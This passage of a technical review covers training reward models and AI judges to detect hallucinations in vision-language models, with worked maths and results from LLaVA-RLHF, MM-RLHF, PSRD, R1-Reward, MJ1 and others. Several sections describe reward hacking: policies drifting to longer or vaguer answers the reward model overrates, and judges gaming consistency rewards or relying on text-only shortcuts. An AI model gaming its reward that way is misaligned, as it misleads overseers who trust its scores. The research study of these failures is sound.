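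Belikova and Rykov call for controlled tests of how detectors perform on differently constructed data. For images, the missing experiment is to train the same model on native errors, on injected errors and on a mixture, with everything else equal. HalluWord would be a good basis because all six models answer the same questions. When one model answers a question wrongly and another answers it correctly, an editor can insert an error of the same type into the correct answer. This yields a native and an injected error about the same image and question, and people can mark both by the same rule.

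Each training set would contain the same number of false words and the same clean answers, including faithful rewrites. A further set could add the injected errors to all the native ones, to test whether injected errors are useful beyond replacing scarce labels. The test set would contain native errors from a model that contributed to none of the training sets. OmniDetect's F1 on its held-out model had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points across training runs, so three runs per set should be enough to distinguish a one-point difference from random variation between runs.

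## Preference pairs and reward models trained on them

Most reward models are trained on preference pairs rather than the word-level labels used to train detectors. Each pair has a single label that covers every difference between the two answers.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simple model of paired comparisons. Each competitor has a positive strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). A reward model's output r can be negative, so the strength of an answer is set to e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

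P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Training should make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the reward of the preferred answer and r_l that of the rejected one. Suppose an image shows three apples, and the reward model gives 2.0 to "There are three apples" and 0.5 to "There are five apples and a banana". The gap is 1.5, so the model puts the probability of the right choice at 0.82, and the loss is 0.20.

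| Gap (r_w − r_l) | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change it most.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two answers in a pair. Rewards of −3.0 and −4.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a reward of 2.0 does not mean that an answer is free of hallucinations. The loss also does not make scores for different questions comparable.

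### What a pair leaves out

The loss doesn't identify the false words. The two apple answers differ in the number, the banana and the length, and the reward model can widen the gap between their scores by responding to any of these. Over many pairs, it learns whichever differences best predict the label, some of which may have nothing to do with the image.

A preferred answer can also contain errors. The instructions for LLaVA-RLHF, an early vision-language model trained on human comparisons, include two descriptions of a busy street. The first wrongly mentions parked vehicles and an Apple store, and the second wrongly mentions a man with an umbrella. The instructions label the second description as better because it has fewer hallucinations. A reward model trained on this pair would learn to score the whole description higher, including its hallucination.

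### LLaVA-RLHF

LLaVA-RLHF, which appeared in 2023, was the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

1. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 98,000 of its original training conversations and about 122,000 examples from datasets that people had annotated. This gave them the starting policy.
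2. They took 10,000 conversations that they had held back and sampled alternative final replies from this policy.
3. Crowdworkers chose the reply with fewer hallucinations. If the two were equal, they chose the more helpful one.
4. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. It has the same design as LLaVA, but its last layer returns a single number at the final token.
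5. They trained the policy on about 72,000 further prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

The comparisons cost $5,000, including trials. On a held-out set, the crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the 28 workers supplied 4,006 of the roughly 15,000 annotations, so about a quarter of the labels reflect one person's habits.

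In early experiments, the reward model often failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. Sun and colleagues call the result reward hacking, because the policy's scores rise without a matching improvement in human judgments. In response, they gave the reward model five human-written captions along with each photograph from MSCOCO, both in training and in use. In their example, the policy calls a restaurant "American Fast Food", but a caption mentions a sign for Mexican fast food, so the reward model can reject the answer without reading the sign. For questions with a known answer, such as multiple-choice questions, a program added 2 points to the reward if the policy answered correctly. Another term penalised long answers to most kinds of question.

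The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general chat quality and MMHal-Bench concentrates on hallucination. Higher is better on both.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with the added information and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF improved the chat score but not the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer answers that the reward model scored highly but that were no more accurate. The full method did better on both, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the other additions.

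Even the full method did not make hallucinations less frequent. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination was 67% after fine-tuning and 68% after RLHF for the smaller policy, and 55% and 57% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The average score can still rise if the answers without hallucinations become more helpful. People did prefer the RLHF answers, which won 35 comparisons, lost 20 and tied 41 for the smaller policy, and won 49, lost 11 and tied 36 for the larger one. The founding case is therefore good evidence that preference pairs can make a model more useful, but weak evidence that they reduce hallucination.

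### Where the two answers come from

Sampling both answers from the current policy, as in LLaVA-RLHF, has the advantage that the pairs contain the policy's own mistakes. But a pair is informative about an error only if one answer contains it and the other does not. Suppose a policy miscounts the apples in 90% of its samples. The chance that two samples include one right and one wrong count is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. With eight samples, the chance of getting at least one of each rises to 57%. If the policy miscounts 99% of the time, the chance with eight samples is only 8%.

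In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve small models with the models' own samples, but on some hard multiple-choice questions all eight samples were wrong. Their dataset, also called MM-RLHF, instead uses answers from several larger models. Annotators write a correct answer when all the answers to a question are equally poor, and insert an error into one when all are equally good.

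A reward model can also select the pairs. *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) used an image generator to make four versions of each scene and kept the one that an image-scoring model rated highest. Open vision-language models then wrote four answers to a question about that image. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. Training LLaVA-1.5 on about 9,000 such pairs lowered its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 51% to 25%.

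This effect is surprisingly large, given that ArmoRM is text-only and could not compare the answers with the image. In the paper's examples, the rejected answers are repetitive or speculative. The pairs may therefore have taught LLaVA-1.5 to speculate less, which would reduce hallucinations without improving how well it perceives images. Automatic selection is cheap, but the labels miss any errors the selecting model cannot detect.

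### Why near-identical pairs isolate the error

Minimal edits, such as the corrections in RLHF-V, produce pairs that share almost all their words. For example, "There are three apples on the table" and "There are five apples on the table" match in length, style and objects, so a reward model can distinguish them only by the words "three" and "five".

In DPO, part of this effect is exact. DPO compares the log probability ratios of the two answers, and each is a sum over tokens:

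log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σ log [π(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Both answers begin with "There are" after the same context, so the terms for those words are equal and cancel in the subtraction. The terms for "three" and "five" do not cancel. Both answers also contain "apples on the table", but these words follow different numbers, so their terms cancel only approximately. But when two answers are written independently, hardly anything after the first differing word cancels, and training changes the probability of many harmless words.

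Inserting an error into an answer isolates that error, but the editor may choose one that the policy would almost never make, and lowering the probability of such an error achieves little. Edits can also leave traces in the wording that predict the label without the image. Correcting the policy's own answers avoids the first problem because the policy wrote the rejected answer.

### IXC-2.5-Reward and MM-RLHF

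Two projects from early 2025 trained general-purpose reward models, with hallucination as one of several concerns. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model into a reward model called IXC-2.5-Reward. They froze the parts that process images and trained the language model and a new scoring layer with the Bradley-Terry loss. The scoring layer uses the average of all token vectors, whereas LLaVA-RLHF uses only the last token's vector.

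Their data combined public preference sets, including the pairs from RLAIF-V, with new pairs. In each new pair, the preferred answer was an existing reference answer, and the rejected answer was sampled from their own model. GPT-4o had rated the rejected answer as worse or, for mathematics and instruction following, a program had found it wrong. The paper does not report how many pairs the data contain or what share concern hallucination.

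In pairs built this way, the rejected answer always comes from the same model and the preferred one never does, so a reward model could lower its loss by recognising that model's style rather than detecting hallucinations. The public pairs weaken this pattern but may not remove it.

More than 50 human annotators spent two months ranking answers to the 29,997 questions in MM-RLHF, which yielded over 120,000 preference pairs. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, then ranked the answers overall. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. About 79% of the questions concern images, 14% videos and 7% safety. This breakdown is by task, so it does not show in how many pairs a hallucination determined the ranking.

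Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model trained on MM-RLHF to weight the pairs during DPO. The usual constant β becomes

β(δ) = β₀ × [1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ))]

where δ is the reward gap between the two answers, and w and k are constants. If β₀ is 0.1 and both constants are 1, a pair with a gap of 1.5 gets β = 0.18 and a pair with a gap of 0.2 gets 0.12. Pairs with a clear difference therefore count for more, which limits the damage from doubtful labels. However, a reward model that cannot count would assign a gap near zero to "three apples" and "five apples", so this scheme gives the least extra weight to errors that the reward model misses.

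Training on MM-RLHF improved conversation much more than faithfulness. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Its average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5% (37 of 96). The share of image descriptions that mention an absent object fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%. The full RLAIF-V method, whose pairs all came from counting false claims, lowered a similar measure from 54.5% to 10.5%. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that labeling pairs by hallucination matters more than the number of pairs.

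### Optimising against an imperfect score

A reward model that is right most of the time on ordinary answers can still be a poor training target, because optimisation searches for the answers it overrates. The objective of RLHF shows how strong this effect can be. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The policy with the highest possible value is

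π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model writes "There are three apples" with probability 0.30 and "There are some apples" with probability 0.05. The reward model scores the vague answer 0.3 higher because it contains no number that could be wrong. If β is 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the vague answer over the specific one by e³, or about 20, making the vague answer more than three times as likely. If β is 0.3, the odds are multiplied by only 2.7, and the specific answer stays about twice as likely. Real training usually stops well before this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

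Whether answers grow longer or shorter depends on what the reward model overrates. With IXC-2.5-Reward, they grew longer. Zang and colleagues removed training pairs whose preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. Without this filter, the policy trained with the reward model averaged 361 tokens per answer instead of 274. It also scored higher on four chat benchmarks, because the models that graded the answers tended to give longer ones higher scores. The researchers kept the filter despite the lower scores.

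### Shorter, vaguer answers

Rewards that punish only false statements push the other way. Suppose the policy can add a claim that is true with probability p. A true claim earns a points and a false one costs b. Adding the claim pays on average if

p > b / (a + b)

If the reward for a true claim (a) and the penalty for a false one (b) are both 1, the policy should include a claim only when it is more likely true than false. If b is 3 and a is still 1, the policy needs to be 75% sure. If a is 0, the policy does best by leaving out everything uncertain.

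In 2023, the smaller LLaVA-RLHF model was already somewhat more cautious after RLHF, answering "yes" less often to POPE's yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image. For absent objects chosen at random, its reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that it wrongly confirmed 5%, down from 8%. But it also recognised only 74% of the objects that were present, down from 81%.

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the makers of MM-RLHF) compares versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, which measures the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated and the share of real objects that the description covers. Training with HSA-DPO cut hallucinated objects from 7.8% to 2.1%, but coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.3%. RLAIF-V cut hallucinated objects to 2.9% and reduced coverage only to 50.2%.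 RLAIF-V balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which may explain why the model lost so little detail.

The losses in these cases are much smaller than the reductions in hallucination. However, coverage counts only objects, so a policy that replaced "three red apples" with "some apples" would lose the number and the colour without changing the score. The loss can also be larger. In the 2026 experiment with *ClaimDiff-RL*, using a single overall score made captions much shorter.

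### Remedies

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, keeps the policy closer to that model but slows both improvement and exploitation. MM-RLHF also added an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers, which stabilises DPO by keeping those answers probable. The best weight for this loss varied, and one small model did better without it.

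Rewarding coverage addresses vagueness more directly. It makes *a* positive in the inequality above, so a claim can be worth including even if it is uncertain. Computing the reward then requires a list of what a good answer should mention, for example from human annotations of the image. Scoring claims separately, as in *ClaimDiff-RL*, is another way to control the balance.

Neither remedy corrects the reward model's own mistakes. To correct them, developers can collect new comparisons of answers from the updated policy and retrain the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on old answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, since the policy has moved towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Sun and colleagues considered repeated collection too expensive and used captions instead. A cheaper option is to have people check mainly the highest-scoring answers, where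 exploited mistakes are most likely to appear, along with a random sample to measure the overall error rate.

### PSRD: a small reward model used while the answer is being written

A reward model can also steer generation without changing the policy's weights. Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding (PSRD), developed by Zhang and colleagues, scores one phrase at a time. In captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for 500 photographs, they found that hallucinations were most frequent at the start of a phrase, so PSRD intervenes there.

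The vision-language model generates and labels the training data without human annotators. It describes MSCOCO photographs, sometimes from a noisy copy of the image and sometimes with a prompt that encourages it to add plausible details. A program splits the descriptions into phrases. The vision-language model then checks each phrase against the clean image, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" serve as labels. This produced about 400,000 supported phrases and 40,000 hallucinated ones.

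The reward model is a version of CLIP, a small model that converts images and texts into vectors and measures how similar they are. Each training pair contains a supported and a hallucinated phrase about the same image, with similarities c⁺ and c⁻. The main loss is

−log σ(c⁺ − c⁻) × p⁺ × p⁻

which is the Bradley-Terry loss weighted by the labeller's confidence in the two labels. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so their gaps are small. With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the unweighted loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 for a tie. A further term therefore penalises any gap smaller than 0.3. Removing this term raised the share of hallucinated objects on AMBER from 3.9% to 5.3%, more than removing any other part of the training loss.

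During generation, PSRD accepts a phrase if its score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it searches for a better one in two stages.

1. It tries the five most probable first words, completes the phrase from each and keeps the version with the highest score.
2. If that score is still too low, it rewrites the phrase with contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of words that a noisy copy of the image would also make likely. It measures how much a small intervention helps and estimates the strength needed to reach the threshold.

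Suppose the threshold is 30 and the best phrase scores 24. An intervention of strength 0.5 raises the score to 27, or 6 points per unit of strength. Reaching 30 should take another 0.5. PSRD adds a 10% margin to that increase, so it tries a strength of 1.05. If the estimate is unreliable, it uses the best phrase found so far.

The table gives the results on AMBER.

| Model | Hallucinated objects, before → after | Real objects covered, before → after |
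|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% → 3.9% | 51.0% → 48.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.7% → 4.7% | 49.4% → 52.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.4% → 4.4% | 46.4% → 47.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.1% → 4.7% | 55.8% → 45.3% |

PSRD reduced hallucination in all four models, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B's coverage of real objects fell by almost a fifth. Steering a fixed policy can therefore also remove correct details. Contrastive decoding helped limit this loss. Without it, LLaVA-1.5-7B covered only 41.7% of the real objects.

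The result on MMHal-Bench is less convincing. The paper reports that PSRD cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 76% to 49%, but the 76% and the accompanying score of 1.55 are exactly the figures Sun and colleagues gave for the original LLaVA, an older model. Wijaya and colleagues put LLaVA-1.5-7B at 51%, and from that baseline PSRD would have lowered the rate by only two percentage points.

Training the reward model took 7.5 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, but every answer then takes longer to generate. At its strictest setting, PSRD took four times as long per question as M3ID, another method that intervenes during decoding. A lower threshold saves time but leaves more hallucinations in the answers.

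## Judges that write out their reasoning before they score

A reward model with a scoring head processes an answer once and returns a number. A generative judge keeps the layer that predicts words, and it writes a critique describing the image and the answer's errors before it gives a verdict. If the prompt asks whether the answer "There are five apples and a banana" is correct, the judge might write "The image shows three apples and no banana" and then "No".

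A generative judge can still supply a number, usually the probability of the verdict "Yes":

reward = P("Yes" | v, x, y, c)

where v is the image, x the question, y the answer and c the critique. Other generative judges compare two answers and name the better one.

The verdict depends on which critique the judge samples. Suppose 70% of sampled critiques count the apples correctly and the verdict always follows the critique. A single verdict is right 70% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 independent samples is right 95% of the time. But if only 30% of critiques count correctly, the vote is right 5% of the time, so voting can amplify a systematic mistake.

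### Training on critiques or on verdicts alone

A judge can learn by imitating examples that contain both a critique and a verdict. Reinforcement learning needs only the verdicts, so ordinary preference pairs are enough. The judge writes its own critiques, and a program checks whether the final verdict matches the label.

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches. They had about 40,000 preference pairs with critiques written by a GPT model. For their main judge, they discarded the critiques and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), giving 90% of the reward for the right verdict and 10% for the right format. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench, where most pairs test hallucination, and on the MM-RLHF test set.

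| Training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitating critiques and verdicts | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| Imitation on a larger set, then reinforcement learning | 57.9% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone | 61.5% | 74.7% |

Imitation alone hardly improved the judge. The two benchmarks disagree on whether it is a useful preparation for reinforcement learning.

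Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, used both. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for 200,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then concentrated on the hard pairs, which GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly at the first attempt. This caused a new problem: the judge sometimes argued that the second answer was better and then chose the first. A pair has only two possible verdicts, so even irrelevant reasoning earns the reward about half the time. The researchers therefore had another model check whether the reasoning agreed with the verdict:

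reward = R × (1 + 0.5 × C) + 0.5 × F

where R, C and F are 1 if the verdict is right, the reasoning agrees with it and the format is correct, and 0 otherwise. In the correct format, a right verdict earns 2.0 with matching reasoning and 1.5 without it. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 either way, so the judge gains nothing by arguing consistently for the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning may also make a judge less dependent on the format of its training examples. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a judge, MT-RL-Judge, on six tasks, such as checking whether an image is safe or matches a description. MT-RL-Judge wrote its reasoning before each verdict. A second judge learned the same tasks by imitation. The second judge scored higher on the original safety task, with an F1 of 89.5 against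 85.2. But when the researchers presented two images instead of one, its F1 on safety fell to 49.4, while MT-RL-Judge scored 82.2. These tasks concern images rather than answers about images, so the result may not carry over to hallucination detection.

### VL-GenRM: using vision tools to make the training data

Building a strong model takes good training data, which usually come from a model that is already strong. A judge that learns only from vision-language models' answers and labels can inherit their mistakes. If a model describes a banana that isn't in the image and then labels that answer correct, the judge learns that the banana is there. In *VL-GenRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried to break this circle with object detectors, which do not depend on a language model's expectations about the text.

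They started from 10,000 images with questions and reference answers, and built the data in four steps.

1. A weak vision-language model answered each question, to supply plausible false answers.
2. A model listed the objects that the answer mentioned with certainty, and two object detectors searched the image for them. If an object was missing, the answer stayed in the data as a hallucination.
3. A stronger vision-language model checked the remaining answers. If one was roughly correct, a language model made a replacement by changing objects in the reference answer. In one example, a zebra with black and white stripes became a deer with brown and white spots.
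4. Qwen2-VL-72B wrote a critique of every answer, with the list of detected objects as a guide.

The second step can mislabel a true answer if the detectors miss a small object. Object detection also does little to verify colours, relations or text.

The judge learned to write the critique first and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the response was of high quality. Zhang and colleagues next had it write critiques for 5,000 further examples per round, and kept those with a large enough margin:

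margin = score after the critique of the good answer − score after the critique of the bad answer

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a margin of 0.7, which passes the threshold of 0.3, while scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a margin of only 0.1 and fail. The judge then trained on the critiques that passed. This selection rewards critiques that lead to the right verdict, but it does not check whether they are true. It also discards every pair that the judge ranks the wrong way round, so some of the original circularity remains. R1-Reward instead concentrates on difficult pairs.

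The table gives accuracy on the hallucination and reasoning pairs of VL-RewardBench.

| Training data | Qwen 7B, hallucination | Qwen 7B, reasoning | InternVL 4B, hallucination | InternVL 4B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without detector checks | 70.1% | 46.9% | 77.2% | 53.1% |
| Checked pairs | 78.2% | 50.6% | 76.6% | 56.0% |
| Checked pairs with step-by-step justifications | 60.4% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
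| Checked pairs with critiques | 78.5% | 62.3% | 80.4% | 59.4% |
| One round of selection added | 82.1% | 58.8% | – | – |
| Two rounds of selection added | 83.6% | 57.9% | – | – |

The detector checks raised Qwen's accuracy on hallucination by about 8 points but did not improve InternVL's. Both models gained about 3 to 4 points on reasoning. Critiques barely changed Qwen's accuracy on hallucination but raised its accuracy on reasoning by almost 12 points. The rounds of selection then improved hallucination detection but lowered accuracy on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report slightly different final scores elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a point or two mean little.

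The judge helped only slightly as a filter. When it chose the best of 16 answers from each of three models, their average score on a chat benchmark rose by 0.9 points compared with no filtering. A Bradley-Terry reward model lowered the average by 1.8 points, although it was the better filter for one of the three models.

### MJ1: observations before claims

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) gives the critique a fixed structure. A model's attention to the visual tokens tends to fall as it writes more text, so MJ1 describes the image first and refers back to that description later.

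| Stage | What the judge writes (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 1. Observations | The image shows three red apples on a table. |
| 2. Claims | A: three apples. B: five apples, a banana. |
| 3. Verification | A's claim matches the observations. Neither of B's claims does. |
| 4. Evaluation | A is more accurate. |
| 5. Scores | A: 9, B: 3 |

The scores run from 1 to 10, and ties are not allowed. Writing the observations before scoring does not make them fully independent of the answers, because both answers are already in the prompt. A judge that has just processed "five apples" in an answer may be more likely to report five.

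Kumar and colleagues trained MJ1 from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They first trained it to imitate reasoning written by another model, then trained it with GRPO. The reward gives up to 0.2 for the format, 1 for the right preference and 1 for consistency.

The consistency reward works as follows.

1. The judge completes all five stages.
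2. A program swaps answers A and B in the prompt, and also swaps the labels in the observations, claims and verification.
3. It deletes the evaluation and scores, and the judge writes them again.
4. The judge earns the reward if its preference follows the answer to its new position.

Before this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the two were better equally often. The reward removed most of this bias, but it doesn't test whether the judge's observations are true. If the judge wrongly observes five apples, the program copies that mistake into the swapped version, and a consistent preference for answer B still earns the point. With a perfect format, a wrong but consistent preference earns 1.2, the same as a right but inconsistent one.

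Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could earn this reward by writing coherent text that ignores the image, which they call "consistency theater". They think this is difficult because the judge must commit to its observations before it evaluates the answers.

MJ1 picked the preferred response in 77.0% of the 4,000 pairs in the Multimodal RewardBench 2 benchmark. The model it started from scored 58.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from 2025, scored 76.3%, a difference from MJ1 of only about 28 pairs. Three of the four subtasks involve judging generated or edited images. The fourth covers reasoning about images and is closest to checking answers for hallucinations. MJ1 scored 76.4% on it and Gemini scored 79.5%. Only 20,000 of MJ1's 70,000 training pairs concern answers about images, and they all come from RLAIF-V.

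A small part of the gain appears without any training. Kumar and colleagues tested the untrained model with the five-stage prompt and with a prompt that only asked for a reasoned comparison, using 500 pairs from each of two subtasks.

| Subtask | Open-ended prompt | Five-stage prompt | MJ1 after training, full subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing | 62.4% | 66.2% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning about images | 53.4% | 55.1% | 76.4% |

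The 1.7-point gain on reasoning amounts to eight or nine pairs and could be chance. Most of MJ1's improvement therefore came from training. Kumar and colleagues did not use the same rewards to train a judge that writes an open-ended critique instead of following the five stages, so how much the stages help during training is unknown.

### Whether reasoning helps with hallucinations

R1-Reward compares four judges that started from the same model and trained on the same 200,000 pairs. The table gives their accuracy on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench.

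| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scoring head | 56.0% |
| Critique, then scoring head | 62.3% |
| Reasoning and verdict, learned by imitation | 72.3% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 85.7% |

Voting over 15 samples raised the last figure to 89.1%. The gains may not come from reasoning alone, because the last two judges compared the answers side by side, whereas the first two scored each answer separately. Some of the training pairs also came from RLAIF-V and POVID, two of the three sources of the benchmark's hallucination pairs, so all four scores may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar data.

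Scoring heads can also do much better than 56%. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 79.8% for Skywork-VL-Reward, a judge of similar size that writes nothing, and 72.5% for UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons at length. UnifiedReward-Think improves on the 58.6% of its predecessor, UnifiedReward, but its training also changed, so the gain may not come from the written reasoning alone.

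*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage method for training a judge to reason before it scores. The judge learned the format from a small set of GPT-4o's critiques, then trained on its own successful reasoning, and finally trained with GRPO on the pairs it had judged wrongly. It outperformed earlier reward models even when it gave its verdict without writing any reasoning, so some of the improvement comes from the training itself.

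VL-GenRM provides the closest comparison of training with and without critiques. Adding critiques raised hallucination scores by 0.3 points for one model and 3.8 for the other. Prompting a judge to reason, without training it to, also has little effect. In LLaVA-Critic-R1, when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was prompted to reason before its verdict, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 50.7% to 52.1%, but its average on ordinary perception tests fell from 58.6 to 57.4. Reasoning can help a judge compare claims and calculate, but it cannot recover a detail that the judge has misperceived. A cleaner test would apply the same reinforcement learning to two judges, one that writes a critique and one that gives only a verdict.

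### When the critique is false

VL-GenRM shows how much the content of a critique matters. When the labelling model received the correct verdict and had to explain it step by step, training on its explanations lowered hallucination accuracy by 18 points for Qwen and 9 for InternVL. For the successful critiques, the model did not receive the verdict, and the prompt limited it to "crucial and obvious" errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations that the longer descriptions carried into training. Having to defend a given verdict may also have encouraged the model to invent evidence, but the experiment changed both instructions at once, so it cannot isolate this effect.

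Trained judges can make false statements too. In one published example, R1-Reward compares two correct answers to a question about how many people visited a zoo fewer than two times. It first counts only the people with no visits, then corrects itself. It then faults both answers for misquoting the question, although both use the words "fewer than 2 times". When Kumar and colleagues replaced the images with a blank grey square, the untrained model still wrote observations, which sometimes happened to agree with the answers' claims.

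A false critique can do harm even if the judge can perceive the image correctly, because plausible text influences verdicts. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 general models as judges, keeping each image, question and answer the same and adding an explanation that supported the answer. On questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, the judges rejected 50.9% of wrong answers without an explanation and 30.0% with one. Across all subjects they also accepted more correct answers, so the explanations mainly made them more lenient.

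Even on easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Reasoning before the verdict did not remove the effect. Telling the judges to answer the question themselves first or to be conservative helped on average, but the benefit varied between models.

In these experiments, the explanation came with the answer. A mistake in a judge's own critique could have a similar influence, because the critique is also plausible text that precedes the verdict. Training data should therefore include wrong answers with convincing explanations. Developers should also check a sample of critiques against the images, since verdict accuracy does not measure how many critiques are false.

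### Cost, and an alternative without written reasoning

Chen and colleagues timed several 7-billion-parameter judges on VL-RewardBench, using one graphics card. Dividing each judge's total time by the benchmark's 1,250 pairs gives the time per pair.

| Judge | Output | GPU-hours | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Score only | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| VL-MDR | Scores on several dimensions | 0.218 | 0.6 |
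| UnifiedReward | Short text | 0.399 | 1.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Long reasoning | 0.518 | 1.5 |

Long reasoning took about 2.4 times as long as a scoring head. Voting over 15 samples could raise this to about 36 times as long if each sample takes as long as the first.

VL-MDR, which Chen and colleagues developed, is a compromise. It divides quality into 21 dimensions, such as object counting, object location and the attributes of a single object. One small layer predicts from the image and question which three dimensions matter most, a second scores the answer on every dimension, and a third sets the weights. The reward is

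R = α₁ σ(s₁) + α₂ σ(s₂) + α₃ σ(s₃)

where the s terms are the scores on the three chosen dimensions, σ maps them to values between 0 and 1, and the weights α add up to 1. Suppose "There are five red apples" gets 0.2 for counting, 0.8 for attributes and 0.9 for location, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward is 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.52, and the low counting score points to the likely problem. It does not identify the false word or give the right number.

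The training data for VL-MDR came from 414,000 existing preference pairs. Three large models chose the relevant dimensions for each pair and compared the answers on those dimensions. The researchers kept the 321,000 pairs on which all three models agreed with the original preference. In a test with 200,000 pairs, this design reached 70.8% overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with 64.6% for a single score. The full version scored 75.2% on hallucination pairs, slightly above UnifiedReward-Think at less than half the cost.

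Generative judges need especially large amounts of compute in best-of-n filtering. LLaVA-Critic-R1 chose among 128 answers by a knockout tournament, which takes 127 written comparisons. A mistake in any of the seven rounds can also eliminate the best answer. If only one answer is good and the judge picks it 80% of the time in each round, that answer wins the tournament with probability 0.8⁷, or 21%.

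A developer could first use a scoring head to narrow the candidates. At the speeds in the table, a tournament among 64 answers takes about 94 seconds. Scoring all 64 with a scoring head and holding a tournament among the best eight takes about 30 seconds, and the good answer has to win only three rounds. But the scoring head must first rank that answer in the top eight.

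## Judges that ignore the image

Ordinary training rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict, whether or not it uses the image it is given. If false answers in the training data differ from true ones in some way that shows in the text, the judge can learn that difference, called a text-only shortcut, instead of comparing the answer with the image. Extra rewards do not necessarily prevent this. For example, a judge can earn MJ1's consistency reward with observations that are wrong.

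Suppose a model inserts counting errors into 100 correct sentences about fruit, and in 80 of them the false number is higher than the true one. A judge that always prefers the smaller number is then right 80% of the time without looking at the image. False answers may also be longer, because the model added an invented detail. They may be more specific, since "a ripe banana in a blue bowl" can be wrong in more ways than "some fruit". They may also carry the model's writing style, which a judge could mistake for a sign of falsehood, as text classifiers did with machine-written news articles.

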